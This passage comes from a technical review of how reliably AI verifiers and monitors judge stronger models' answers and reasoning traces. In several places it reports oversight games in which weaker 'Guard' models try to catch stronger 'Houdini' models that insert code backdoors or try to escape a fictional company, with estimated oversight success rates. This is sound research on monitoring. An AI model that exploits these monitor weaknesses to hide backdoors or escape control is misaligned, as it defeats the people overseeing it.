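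This is zero when *s* = 1/*m*, so a verifier that solves the problem no more often than chance also judges answers no better than chance. If it always gets a three-option problem wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts half the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25. With ten options, its balanced accuracy is 0.44. Zhou, Xu and colleagues give much the same explanation for their below-chance results. These results occurred on hard problems in the text-reasoning set, which includes three-option questions, but not in mathematics or on the ten-option knowledge questions.

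### Wrong answers from stronger provers

The prover's strength, by contrast, had little effect on how often verifiers accepted correct answers but a large effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. The acceptance rate for correct answers was mostly above 70% and rose towards 100% for the strongest provers. On maths problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

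Stronger models tend to fail on harder problems, which alone could have produced this result. The researchers controlled for this by using only problems that every prover had answered incorrectly at least once, and counting one wrong solution from each prover per problem. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B also come from the same developer and may share blind spots, but rejection rates fell for nearly all the verifiers in all three subjects.

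In the examples the researchers examined, strong provers typically overlooked a case early on and then reasoned consistently from that mistake, whereas weak provers contradicted themselves. A larger analysis of 98,782 wrong solutions found that surface errors (contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers) became rarer as provers became stronger. However, GPT-4.1-mini also did this labelling, and it may have missed some of the strong provers' errors if such errors are harder to detect in general.

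The change matters to anyone who uses a verifier to filter answers. Suppose a weak prover is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 85% of its correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 73%. If a strong prover is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts all its correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones, filtering raises accuracy only from 90% to 92%. In the experiments, filtering also helped the weaker model more. On 181 moderately easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B's solving rate was 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B's, but the lead fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

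A verifier's false acceptance rate measured on a weaker model's mistakes can be far lower than its rate on a stronger prover's mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a verifier's test set should consist of errors made by the prover it will check.

Deliberate flaws may not follow the same rule. In the backdoor game of Engels and colleagues, stronger models had higher Houdini ratings, but only because they produced working backdoors more often. The Guard was just as likely to catch a working backdoor whether a strong or a weak model had written it. Suppose the Guard misses half of all working backdoors. A Houdini that produces one in 40% of attempts wins 20% of games, and one that produces one in 80% of attempts wins 40%. Their ratings differ by about 170 points, even though the Guard is equally good at detecting their backdoors. Engels and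 colleagues note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, so better attackers might still hide backdoors more effectively on a harder task.

### Where a more capable verifier helps

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that this relationship depended on difficulty. The table gives their results for mathematics.

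| Average solving rate of the problems | Balanced accuracy as the verifier's own solving rate rises |
|---|---|
| 10 to 30% (hard) | Rises at first, then levels off at about 0.65 |
| 40 to 50% (medium) | Rises steadily, almost in a straight line |
| 80 to 90% (easy) | Rises steadily, then steeply once the verifier solves about 90% |

Extra capability helps a verifier most reliably on medium problems. Models differ widely in how many of these problems they can solve, and a verifier that compares answers makes fewer mistakes with each additional one it can solve.

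On easy problems, even weak verifiers recognise most correct answers. The remaining differences come from other skills, such as spotting a subtle error in a strong model's solution. The steep rise at the end is probably partly due to measuring capability by solving rate, which barely distinguishes between models when it is near 100%.

The levelling off on hard problems is more difficult to explain. Zhou, Xu and colleagues argue that even the best verifiers solve too few of these problems, at most about 60%. But in one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, and both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. If the models had only been comparing answers with their own, Qwen3-32B should have scored somewhat higher. It may have recognised more correct answers but also accepted more wrong ones.

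In some cases, a verifier might even have done better by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of medium problems, but its balanced accuracy as a verifier on them was only about 0.75. If it had ignored the solutions and accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have accepted about 80% of the correct ones. It would also have rejected roughly 80% or more of the wrong ones, because it could match a wrong answer only when its own was wrong. That gives a balanced accuracy of at least about 0.80. These figures are approximate, but they suggest that reading a plausible solution can make a capable verifier's verdict worse.

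These 15 models reasoned only briefly. The researchers also tested two Qwen3 models in a mode with much longer reasoning. Like the other verifiers, these two accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer errors from stronger provers. Unlike the others, they also caught more errors on easier problems, so longer reasoning seems to help a verifier most on problems that aren't too hard for it.

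A stronger verifier can also add little when the prover is strong. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as the filter was smaller with stronger provers, and also on very easy and very hard problems. In those cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by much more than 10 points.

In the games of Engels and colleagues, the value of extra capability also depends on the form of oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company. The last column gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

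| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Rises slightly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays about level | 9.4% |

The same gap can therefore have different effects at different levels of capability. Suppose a Guard gains one game point for every point of general ability, while the Houdini's rating stays level, as in Debate. If the Guard starts 200 game points behind, it wins 24% of the time. If both models then gain 200 points of general ability, the gap between them is unchanged, but the Guard wins half the time.

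The success rates assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one that then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. A single check would do no better. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other rates but close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The general ratings of the 14 models spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so all four rates come from extending the fitted lines beyond any gap the researchers could test.

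### What acceptance signals for different model pairs

In *Trust but Verify*, Zhang and colleagues test more recent models on GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Their results show what happens when a verifier reaches the limit of its competence. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it during the dialogue. They report results separately for dialogues where the prover's first answer was right and those where it was wrong.

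The ratio of the two acceptance rates shows how much an acceptance should change someone's mind:

> Odds that an accepted answer is correct = odds before checking × (true acceptance rate / false acceptance rate)

A ratio of 1 means that acceptance carries no information.

| Test | Prover and verifier | First answers correct | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Ratio | Accepted answers correct |
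|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 76.3% | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 | 93.5% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3% | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12.2 | 97.6% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 96.0% | 57.4% | 37.5% | 1.5 | 97.3% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 18.7% | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 | 15.2% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 | 59.0% |

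The GPT-5.4 and Gemini pairs on GPQA have almost the same precision, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right so often that about 96% of its accepted answers would have been correct even if its verifier, Flash-Lite, had accepted answers at random. Both ratios are rough because they rest on few false acceptances. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 2 of 45 wrong answers, and Flash-Lite accepted 3 of 8.

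Sonnet and Haiku are the most informative pair because they were tested on both GPQA and HLE. Their gap in training compute was the same on both tests, but Haiku's acceptance raised the odds of a correct answer more than fourfold on GPQA and slightly lowered them on HLE. Accepted HLE answers were correct 15.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the final answers to the other questions. The 95% interval for this difference just includes zero, so Haiku's acceptance may have been uninformative rather than misleading, but it was clearly not a sign that an answer was correct.

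*Trust but Verify* attributes the reversal to Haiku's lack of knowledge. A verifier needs some grasp of the subject to challenge an answer, so Haiku may have questioned claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it by recording which claims Haiku challenged and why. The stronger HLE pair did better overall, but its results varied by subject. In mathematics, 76.7% of its accepted answers were correct, compared with 27.6% of the rest. In engineering, accepted answers were correct less often than the rest (31.2% against 55.6%), but there were only 25 questions.

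Most of these comparisons change the prover and the verifier together, so they do not isolate the verifier's effect. One comparison in *Trust but Verify* keeps Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover on GPQA and replaces Flash-Lite with the stronger GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier. The gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers grew from 6.6 to 17.3 points. However, the GPT-5.5-pro run allowed up to six attempts per question and the Flash-Lite run only one, which may explain part of the increase.

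Scores can differ even when the prover and verifier are the same two models. *Trust but Verify* reports that Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's GPQA answers and that 84.2% of the accepted answers were correct (the precision). When Haiku's instructions required at least one challenge before acceptance, it accepted 65% and precision rose to 89.9%. Zhang and colleagues report that Haiku accepted only 55%, with a precision of 93.5%. If precision is the only score, a stricter verifier can therefore look more capable because it accepts fewer answers.

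## Would another verifier, or another measure, rank the same outputs the same way?

Haiku's precision rose when researchers changed only its instructions. Replacing the verifier can change scores much more and reverse the ranking of two provers.

Suppose prover A gets 72 of 100 problems right but writes a third of those answers in an unusual form, such as 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. Prover B gets 60 right, all in the standard form. A checker that compares the text of each answer with the key accepts 48 of A's solutions and 60 of B's. A lenient model judge that accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones accepts 79 of A's and 70 of B's. B ranks higher under the text checker and A ranks higher under the model judge, although the solutions are the same.

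Real verifiers differ by similar amounts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers judged rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the right one. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so naming the software is not enough to identify the verifier. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that any claim of correctness come with the method for extracting the answer, the verifier's version, the filtering rule and the known failure modes.

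Model judges can differ even on responses with no content. When the response was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and GPT-o1 6.0%.

### Which way verifiers err

The review by Gupta and Joshi includes error rates for three common types of verifier. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. A language-model verifier reads the response and gives a verdict. A reward model scores the response, and a chosen cut-off turns that score into a verdict.

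| Verifier | Test | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model) | Calibration sets with artificial errors | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

All of the rule-based checker's errors are rejections of correct answers. Such checkers accept 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58% in general science, probably because science answers can take more forms. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. They had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

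The language model accepts more wrong answers than the reward model but rejects fewer correct ones. If half of a prover's answers are correct, these rates give a precision of 71% for the language model and 97% for the reward model. The reward model would reject about two in five correct answers, compared with one in six for the language model. The comparison is only rough, because the reward model was tested on different problems and on artificial errors.

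Gupta and Joshi warn that whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects outputs depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type. One rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Test suites for programs usually err by accepting incorrect programs, but 61.9% of the software repair tests that a language model had written were defective and rejected the reference repair. Researchers therefore have to measure a verifier's errors rather than infer them from its type.

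Nine leading models used as judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Even a ranking they all agree on may therefore reflect a shared bias.

### Transfer utility

Verifier accuracy depends on final verdicts, but a weaker model can also use a stronger model's reasoning to solve the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, turn this into a measure called transfer utility. They apply it to reasoning traces, the working text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The procedure is:

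1. Take a trace that led to the right answer and divide it into sentences.
2. Give a weak model the problem and the first three sentences, as if it had written them itself, and let it continue to an answer.
3. Do the same with the first six sentences, the first nine and so on, up to the whole trace.
4. Mark each of the weak model's answers right or wrong, and average the results over the length of the trace.

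Traces differ in length, so the researchers express each stopping point as a percentage of the trace and sort the results into 50 equal portions. First-order transfer utility is the average height of the resulting curve:

> Transfer utility = average of μ(*x*) for *x* = 2%, 4%, …, 100%

μ(*x*) is a weak model's accuracy after reading the first portion *x* of each trace, averaged over traces and then over weak models. Four portions are enough for a small example.

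| Trace | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% | After 100% | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the key step early | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 0.75 |
| Explains the key step last | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.25 |
| Opens with the answer | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1.00 |

All three traces reach the right answer, and a perfect verifier would accept all of them. Transfer utility distinguishes between them, but it gives the maximum score to the trace that opens with the answer, even though that trace may explain nothing.

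Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a second measure, based on the portion at which the weak model first answers correctly. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces first solved at portion *x*, then:

> Second-order transfer utility = −Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) / log(number of portions)

With four portions, the score is 1 if the weak model first solves a quarter of the traces at each portion. It is 0 if the model first solves every trace at the opening portion, or every trace at the last. However, each trace contributes only one point to the calculation, so a set of traces that each reveal the whole solution in one sentence, at a different place each time, would also score 1.

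### What the rankings show

The researchers collected 84,396 traces by giving 12 openly available reasoning models the same 7,033 problems. These were 5,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion.

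To compare the 12 reasoning models fairly, the researchers measured transfer utility only on the 1,761 problems that all of them had solved. These were a quarter of the total, so the rankings provide little evidence about traces for hard problems. The table shows six of the models, with trace lengths averaged over the three datasets.

| Reasoning model | Problems solved | Average trace length (tokens) | Transfer utility rank |
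|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 960 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 686 | 7 |

Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. More accurate models tended to write traces that helped weak models less, but the tendency is weak, and Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 are clear exceptions. The paper's 95% interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is too narrow because it comes from resampling traces while keeping the same models and datasets. An ordinary interval for 36 independent points would run from about −0.65 to −0.06, and these points are not independent because they come from only 12 models.

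Length matters more, with a correlation of +0.68. Longer traces probably spell out steps that a weak model would otherwise have to work out. The link between accuracy and transfer utility hardly changes when adjusted for length (−0.37), so brevity alone doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B ranks so low.

Human checkers under a time limit might rank the models very differently. An average OpenReasoning-32B trace would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and Kirchner and colleagues allowed their checkers 45 seconds.

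Some traces also score well because they state the answer early. In mathematics, 15.6% of correct traces gave it before the halfway point. When the researchers counted only the portions before the answer appeared, the new ranking still correlated fairly well with the original (0.84 on average). But Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science.

### Stable rankings and unstable error rates

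The two weak models ranked the 12 reasoning models in much the same order. Their rank correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.96 in science and 0.93 on the logic puzzles, or about 0.90 on average. Rankings from a third weak model, OLMo-3-7B, correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. On smaller sets of problems, rankings from stronger models with up to 70 billion parameters correlated with Phi's at 0.74 to 0.93. The order was also fairly stable across subjects, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the ranking by accuracy.

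Rankings can still favour models related to the one that continues the traces. When a larger Qwen model replaced Phi in that role, the four reasoning models built on Qwen rose an average of two places in the mathematics ranking.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores. If one verifier accepts 5%, 10% and 15% of three provers' wrong answers, and another accepts 40%, 60% and 80%, they rank the provers identically, but the second verifier is far less safe to rely on. Transfer utility scores also differ in size. In mathematics, the reasoning models averaged 0.53 with Phi and 0.36 with Llama.

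Verifiers that agree on transfer utility may still give different verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues had Phi, OLMo and Llama judge whether traces were correct. The next table gives the share of wrong mathematics traces that each judge rejected, where the mistakes were made by four reasoning models themselves.

| Reasoning model | Phi | OLMo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73.0% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
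| QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 43.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5% | 77.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.9% | 14.4% | 33.6% |

The false acceptance rate for Kimi-K2's mistakes is thus 27%, 77% or 64%, depending on the verifier. The verifiers also rank the models differently. Phi rejected about equal shares of Kimi-K2's and Gemma's wrong traces, while OLMo rejected more than three times as large a share of Gemma's as of Kimi-K2's. Across all 11 reasoning models in this test, the rank correlation between Phi's and OLMo's rejection rates works out at about 0.53, compared with 0.96 for their transfer utility rankings in mathematics.

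Llama's balanced accuracy on this test was 0.50, no better than chance, so a high figure in its column shows only that Llama often rejected the checked model's traces, whether or not they were correct.

In mathematics, Phi's rejections were more often justified for reasoning models with higher transfer utility. This relationship was weaker or absent in the other subjects. Roytburg and colleagues don't claim that raising transfer utility would make traces easier to verify.

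### Reward-model scores

If reward models reward reasoning that a weaker model can use, their scores should rise with transfer utility. The researchers tested two reward models, from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI, that score a whole response, and a process reward model, which scores each step.

On the problems that every reasoning model had solved, the correlations with transfer utility were close to zero (−0.08, −0.09 and −0.05). Over all the traces, the first two were somewhat more negative (−0.26 and −0.30), which the paper attributes to differences in accuracy. Training a model to raise such scores would therefore provide little direct reward for writing traces that weaker models can follow.

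The scores from the two whole-response models did correlate with second-order transfer utility, at 0.49 and 0.46 over all the traces. But that measure has a correlation of −0.91 with length, so these reward models may simply have given shorter traces higher scores. Other evidence suggests that reward scores depend partly on style. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from training against a process reward model.

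When every answer is correct, a verifier that scores only correctness should give them all the same score, whatever their transfer utility. These results therefore don't show that reward models are bad at assessing correctness.

### Ratings of legibility and coverage

Asking a model judge to rate the text takes less compute than running a weak model thousands of times. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses two ratings, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the model's answer.

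The judge's instructions include the example of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a hypotenuse of 5. A complete derivation in English scores 4 for both legibility and coverage. The same derivation in German scores 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, because the question was in English. A trace that says only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25.

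The researchers rated only traces that led to correct answers on difficult tasks, so that they could measure whether successful reasoning was visible without including the confusion that often accompanies failure. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model that wrote the trace | Legibility, Pro → Flash | Coverage, Pro → Flash |
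|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 → 99.7 | 99.4 → 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97.9 → 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 → 99.6 | 96.7 → 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 → 97.8 | 98.1 → 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 → 93.6 | 95.3 → 94.0 |

The two judges ranked the models in the same order for legibility and nearly the same order for coverage. But Qwen3 fell 2.7 points short of a perfect legibility score with one judge and 6.4 points short with the other. The judges also come from the same family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges would be.

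Scores this close to the maximum can serve their intended purpose of showing developers whether a later model has become much less readable, but they barely distinguish between current models. Transfer utility differs widely between two of these models. In mathematics, it was 0.35 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1, although both had almost perfect legibility ratings. The coverage ratings put the two in the same order as transfer utility, but only 1.4 points apart with Pro as the judge. The two studies used different problems, so this comparison is indirect.

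Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that coverage also depends on the judge's ability, since a more capable judge lets a trace leave out more steps and still get full marks. A strong judge can fill a gap without noticing it, so its coverage rating may be too high for a weaker reader.

The model that writes the traces can also be a source of error. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had GPT-4o rate the legibility of traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 100 GPQA questions, with higher scores meaning less legible text. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, with a different company running the model. The average score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20.3% to zero. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%, which suggests that the first company's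 version of the model was faulty.

Jose found the new results convincing and agreed that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims. He also mentioned criticism that the judge had given high illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports that illegible reasoning is difficult to reproduce with open models and that model judges are limited in what they can detect. A legibility rating therefore depends on the judge, the instructions and the particular copy of the model that wrote the text.

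### Wrong but fluent answers

Each of these measures captures something that verifier accuracy leaves out, but several can be high for a well-written wrong answer.

| Measure | What it captures | Score for a fluent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer utility | How soon a weaker model can finish the solution | Usually low |
| Legibility rating | Whether a reader can follow the text | Can be perfect |
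| Coverage rating | Whether the text leaves out steps | Can be high if the text gives every step towards its wrong answer |
| Reward-model score | Whatever its training taught it to prefer, which may include style | Can be high |

The misleading solution about Shawna's father, which ends in 75, is fully legible and contains every step needed to reach that answer. Emmons and colleagues would leave it unrated because the answer is wrong, but someone without the answer key couldn't apply that filter. Even when the answer is right, bad reasoning doesn't lower the ratings if good reasoning is also present. In another of their examples, a trace correctly derives 5, then rejects it because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92. Because the final answer is still 5, the trace scores 4 on both ratings.

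Transfer utility would be low for the solution ending in 75, because a weak model that followed it would answer 75, which researchers would mark wrong. When Roytburg and colleagues tested traces with wrong answers, transfer utility was an average of 0.33 lower. Phi's average in mathematics fell from 0.53 to 0.19.

The answer key detects the error here, not the weak model. The weak model's task is to continue the reasoning, and if it faithfully copies a strong model's steps, it will copy the mistakes too. Transfer utility can therefore be high on correct traces even when the false acceptance rate is high on wrong ones.

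### Model verifiers and human checkers

There is very little evidence on whether models and people reach the same verdicts on the same solutions. Roytburg and colleagues had a model judge and two people count the changes of approach in 60 traces, and the rank correlation between the judge's counts and the people's was 0.72. Neither the judge nor the people had to decide whether the reasoning was correct, and the study did not otherwise test human checkers.

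Emmons and colleagues intend their ratings to reflect what a person could follow, but they report no study in which people rated the same traces. They revised the judge's instructions until its scores for altered versions of one chemistry solution matched the ones they expected. They then confirmed that scores fell when they encoded or scrambled other traces or removed steps. These tests show that the judge's scores fall when a trace is severely damaged, but not that they match readers' judgments of ordinary text.

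The most relevant evidence comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who found that training a prover to convince a small model also made the prover's solutions easier for contractors to judge. The trend was the same for the model and the contractors, but they may still have been wrong about different solutions. RAND, a US research institute, found that its best automated grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, and sometimes better, at grading open-ended answers, though its researchers call that comparison preliminary.

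Equal accuracy does not show that two verifiers would judge the same outputs the same way. A model and a person who each misjudge 20% of solutions would agree on every solution if they made the same mistakes, but on only 60% if they had no mistakes in common. Measuring their agreement requires verdicts from both on the same solutions.

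## How much do the scores depend on the problems, the errors and the answer key?

With a fixed prover and verifier, the false acceptance rate still depends on the problems in the test. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of errors on 99% of problem types and every error on the remaining 1%. Averaged over all types, its false acceptance rate is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%. But a prover that can choose the problem will pick a type on which the verifier accepts every error. A test of 100 randomly chosen problems has a 37% chance of including none of these types, in which case the measured rate would be about 1%.

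### Averages over problems and guarantees for each one

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate two goals for a verifier that learns from examples. The simpler goal is a low average error. The verifier reads a solution step by step and may misjudge at most a share ε of solutions from the same source as its training examples. Suppose there are |*H*| candidate verifiers and one of them is perfect. With probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that makes no mistakes on *m* labelled solutions will meet the goal if

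> *m* = (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million candidates, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, *m* is about 1,700.

This guarantee fails once a prover uses the verdicts to revise its solution. If the verifier rejects step 5, the prover can replace that step and try again until the verifier accepts. The final solution has then been selected from many attempts and may look nothing like the training examples, so the 1% figure no longer applies to it.

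The stronger goal is a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems accepts correct solutions and no faulty ones. If each problem has only a few reference solutions and the learner sees them all, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of |*H*|. If a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees just one at random, the number can grow in proportion to |*H*|, so a million candidate verifiers might require about a million examples. Because the guarantee covers only most problems, a prover that can choose the problem may still find one where a trustable verifier accepts a wrong solution.

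Some designed protocols have no such exceptions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives six families of tasks in which the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million, whatever strategy the prover uses. That chance depends on the verifier's random challenges, not on the choice of problem, so searching for a weak problem doesn't help the prover. The learned verifiers in the experiments so far have no such bound, only averages.

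### Which problems the contractors judged

The human study by Kirchner and colleagues averages over a selection of fairly easy GSM8K problems. The researchers sampled 128 solutions per problem and dropped the problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which removed about a third of the problems in each round.

The excluded problems are those the prover almost always or almost never solves. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, all 128 solutions are correct with probability *p*¹²⁸.

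| Prover's solving rate on the problem | Chance that all 128 solutions are correct |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 88% |

The same figures apply in reverse to problems the prover solves 5%, 1% or 0.1% of the time. Because the dataset is easy, most of the excluded problems were probably ones the prover always solved.

Leaving out the problems that a prover reliably solves probably makes its solutions look harder to check than they would be in ordinary use. With the model trained only for correctness, contractors lost less accuracy on these problems, and someone who saw all of the model's answers would mostly see answers to them. Leaving out the problems that a prover never solves makes its solutions look easier to check if its mistakes on those problems are unusually convincing.

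The exclusions may also affect comparisons between provers. If the researchers applied them to each prover separately, better provers were judged on harder problems, because more of the easy ones were solved every time and therefore excluded. This would exaggerate the loss of legibility in the model trained only for correctness. It would also understate the helpful prover's improvement from round to round, so the improvement is the more reliable of the two results.

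Balancing the sample changes how much each problem counts. Suppose a prover solves the easier half of the remaining problems 95% of the time and the harder half 20% of the time. People accept 10% of the wrong solutions to the easier problems and 40% of those to the harder ones. If the sample has one wrong solution per problem, the measured false acceptance rate is 25%. In ordinary use, 94% of the wrong solutions would come from the harder problems, so the rate would be 38%.

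The starting model had also seen some GSM8K training problems during its additional training on mathematics. The researchers repeated the game with a model that had not had this additional training, and the dynamics were similar.

### Inserted errors and natural errors

Researchers can control for difficulty by inserting errors into correct solutions. But Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

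Roytburg and colleagues tested weak models as monitors on both inserted and natural errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the inserted errors by adding one subtle mistake to a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong final answer. In the example in its instructions, 4 apples at $2 each and 2 oranges at $3 each cost $14, but the altered solution calculates 2 × 3 as 5 and gets $13. The natural errors came from problems that most of the reasoning models had failed.

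The paper reports F1 scores and treats a wrong trace as the positive case. Recall is then the share of wrong traces that the monitor rejects, which is one minus the false acceptance rate. Precision is the share of rejected traces that are actually wrong. F1 is their harmonic mean:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B's traces with Phi as the monitor.

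| Subject | False acceptance rate, inserted → natural | F1, inserted → natural |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 22.8% → 65.1% | 0.832 → 0.470 |
| Law-school logic puzzles | 64.6% → 9.3% | 0.430 → 0.930 |
| Graduate science | 71.4% → 74.6% | 0.289 → 0.342 |

In mathematics, Phi missed about two-thirds of GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors but fewer than a quarter of the inserted ones, so a test with only inserted errors would have understated how often it misses natural ones. F1 is a poor measure of this failure, because a monitor that rejected every trace would score 0.67 on an equal mix of correct and wrong traces (recall 1, precision 0.5), which is higher than Phi's 0.470.

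The natural errors came from harder problems, which may explain part of the fall. But difficulty affected all the reasoning models, and their results differed widely. F1 fell from 0.934 to 0.804 for Kimi-K2 and rose from 0.849 to 0.894 for QwQ-32B. Something about GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes therefore seems to make them hard for Phi to spot, although this strong model may also fail on harder problems than the others do.

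The inserted errors may also have been too easy to detect because Gemini's editing changed the length of the traces. Its versions of GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces were typically 11% longer than the originals, and only 52% met the researchers' own standard of being within 15% of the original length. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have left other signs of its editing.

The reversal on the logic puzzles is harder to explain. Some failed attempts may have reached the limit of 8,192 tokens and stopped without a conclusion, which would be easy to notice. This would fit the results for the two Gemma models, which write short traces and had only 7% and 14% of their natural errors on these puzzles rejected by Phi. Inserted errors made the monitor look better in one subject and worse in another, so no single correction can convert scores on inserted errors into scores on natural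 ones.

### Why transfer utility stops predicting in science

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether transfer utility, which measures how early in a trace a weaker model can reach the right answer, predicts how well a monitor does. The table gives Phi's balanced accuracy over all the reasoning models, and the rank correlation between a model's transfer utility and Phi's F1 score on that model's traces. Each cell lists the result for inserted errors first.

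| Subject | Phi's balanced accuracy | Correlation with F1 | Correlation adjusted for trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.87, 0.79 | +0.85, +0.81 | +0.75, +0.58 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.65, 0.83 | +0.66, +0.59 | +0.48, +0.08 |
| Science | 0.57, 0.54 | +0.06, −0.71 | −0.17, −0.44 |

Transfer utility predicted Phi's performance well in mathematics, less reliably on the logic puzzles, and not usefully in science. Each correlation is based on only 11 reasoning models, so the smaller correlations could easily be due to chance, but the overall pattern is still clear.

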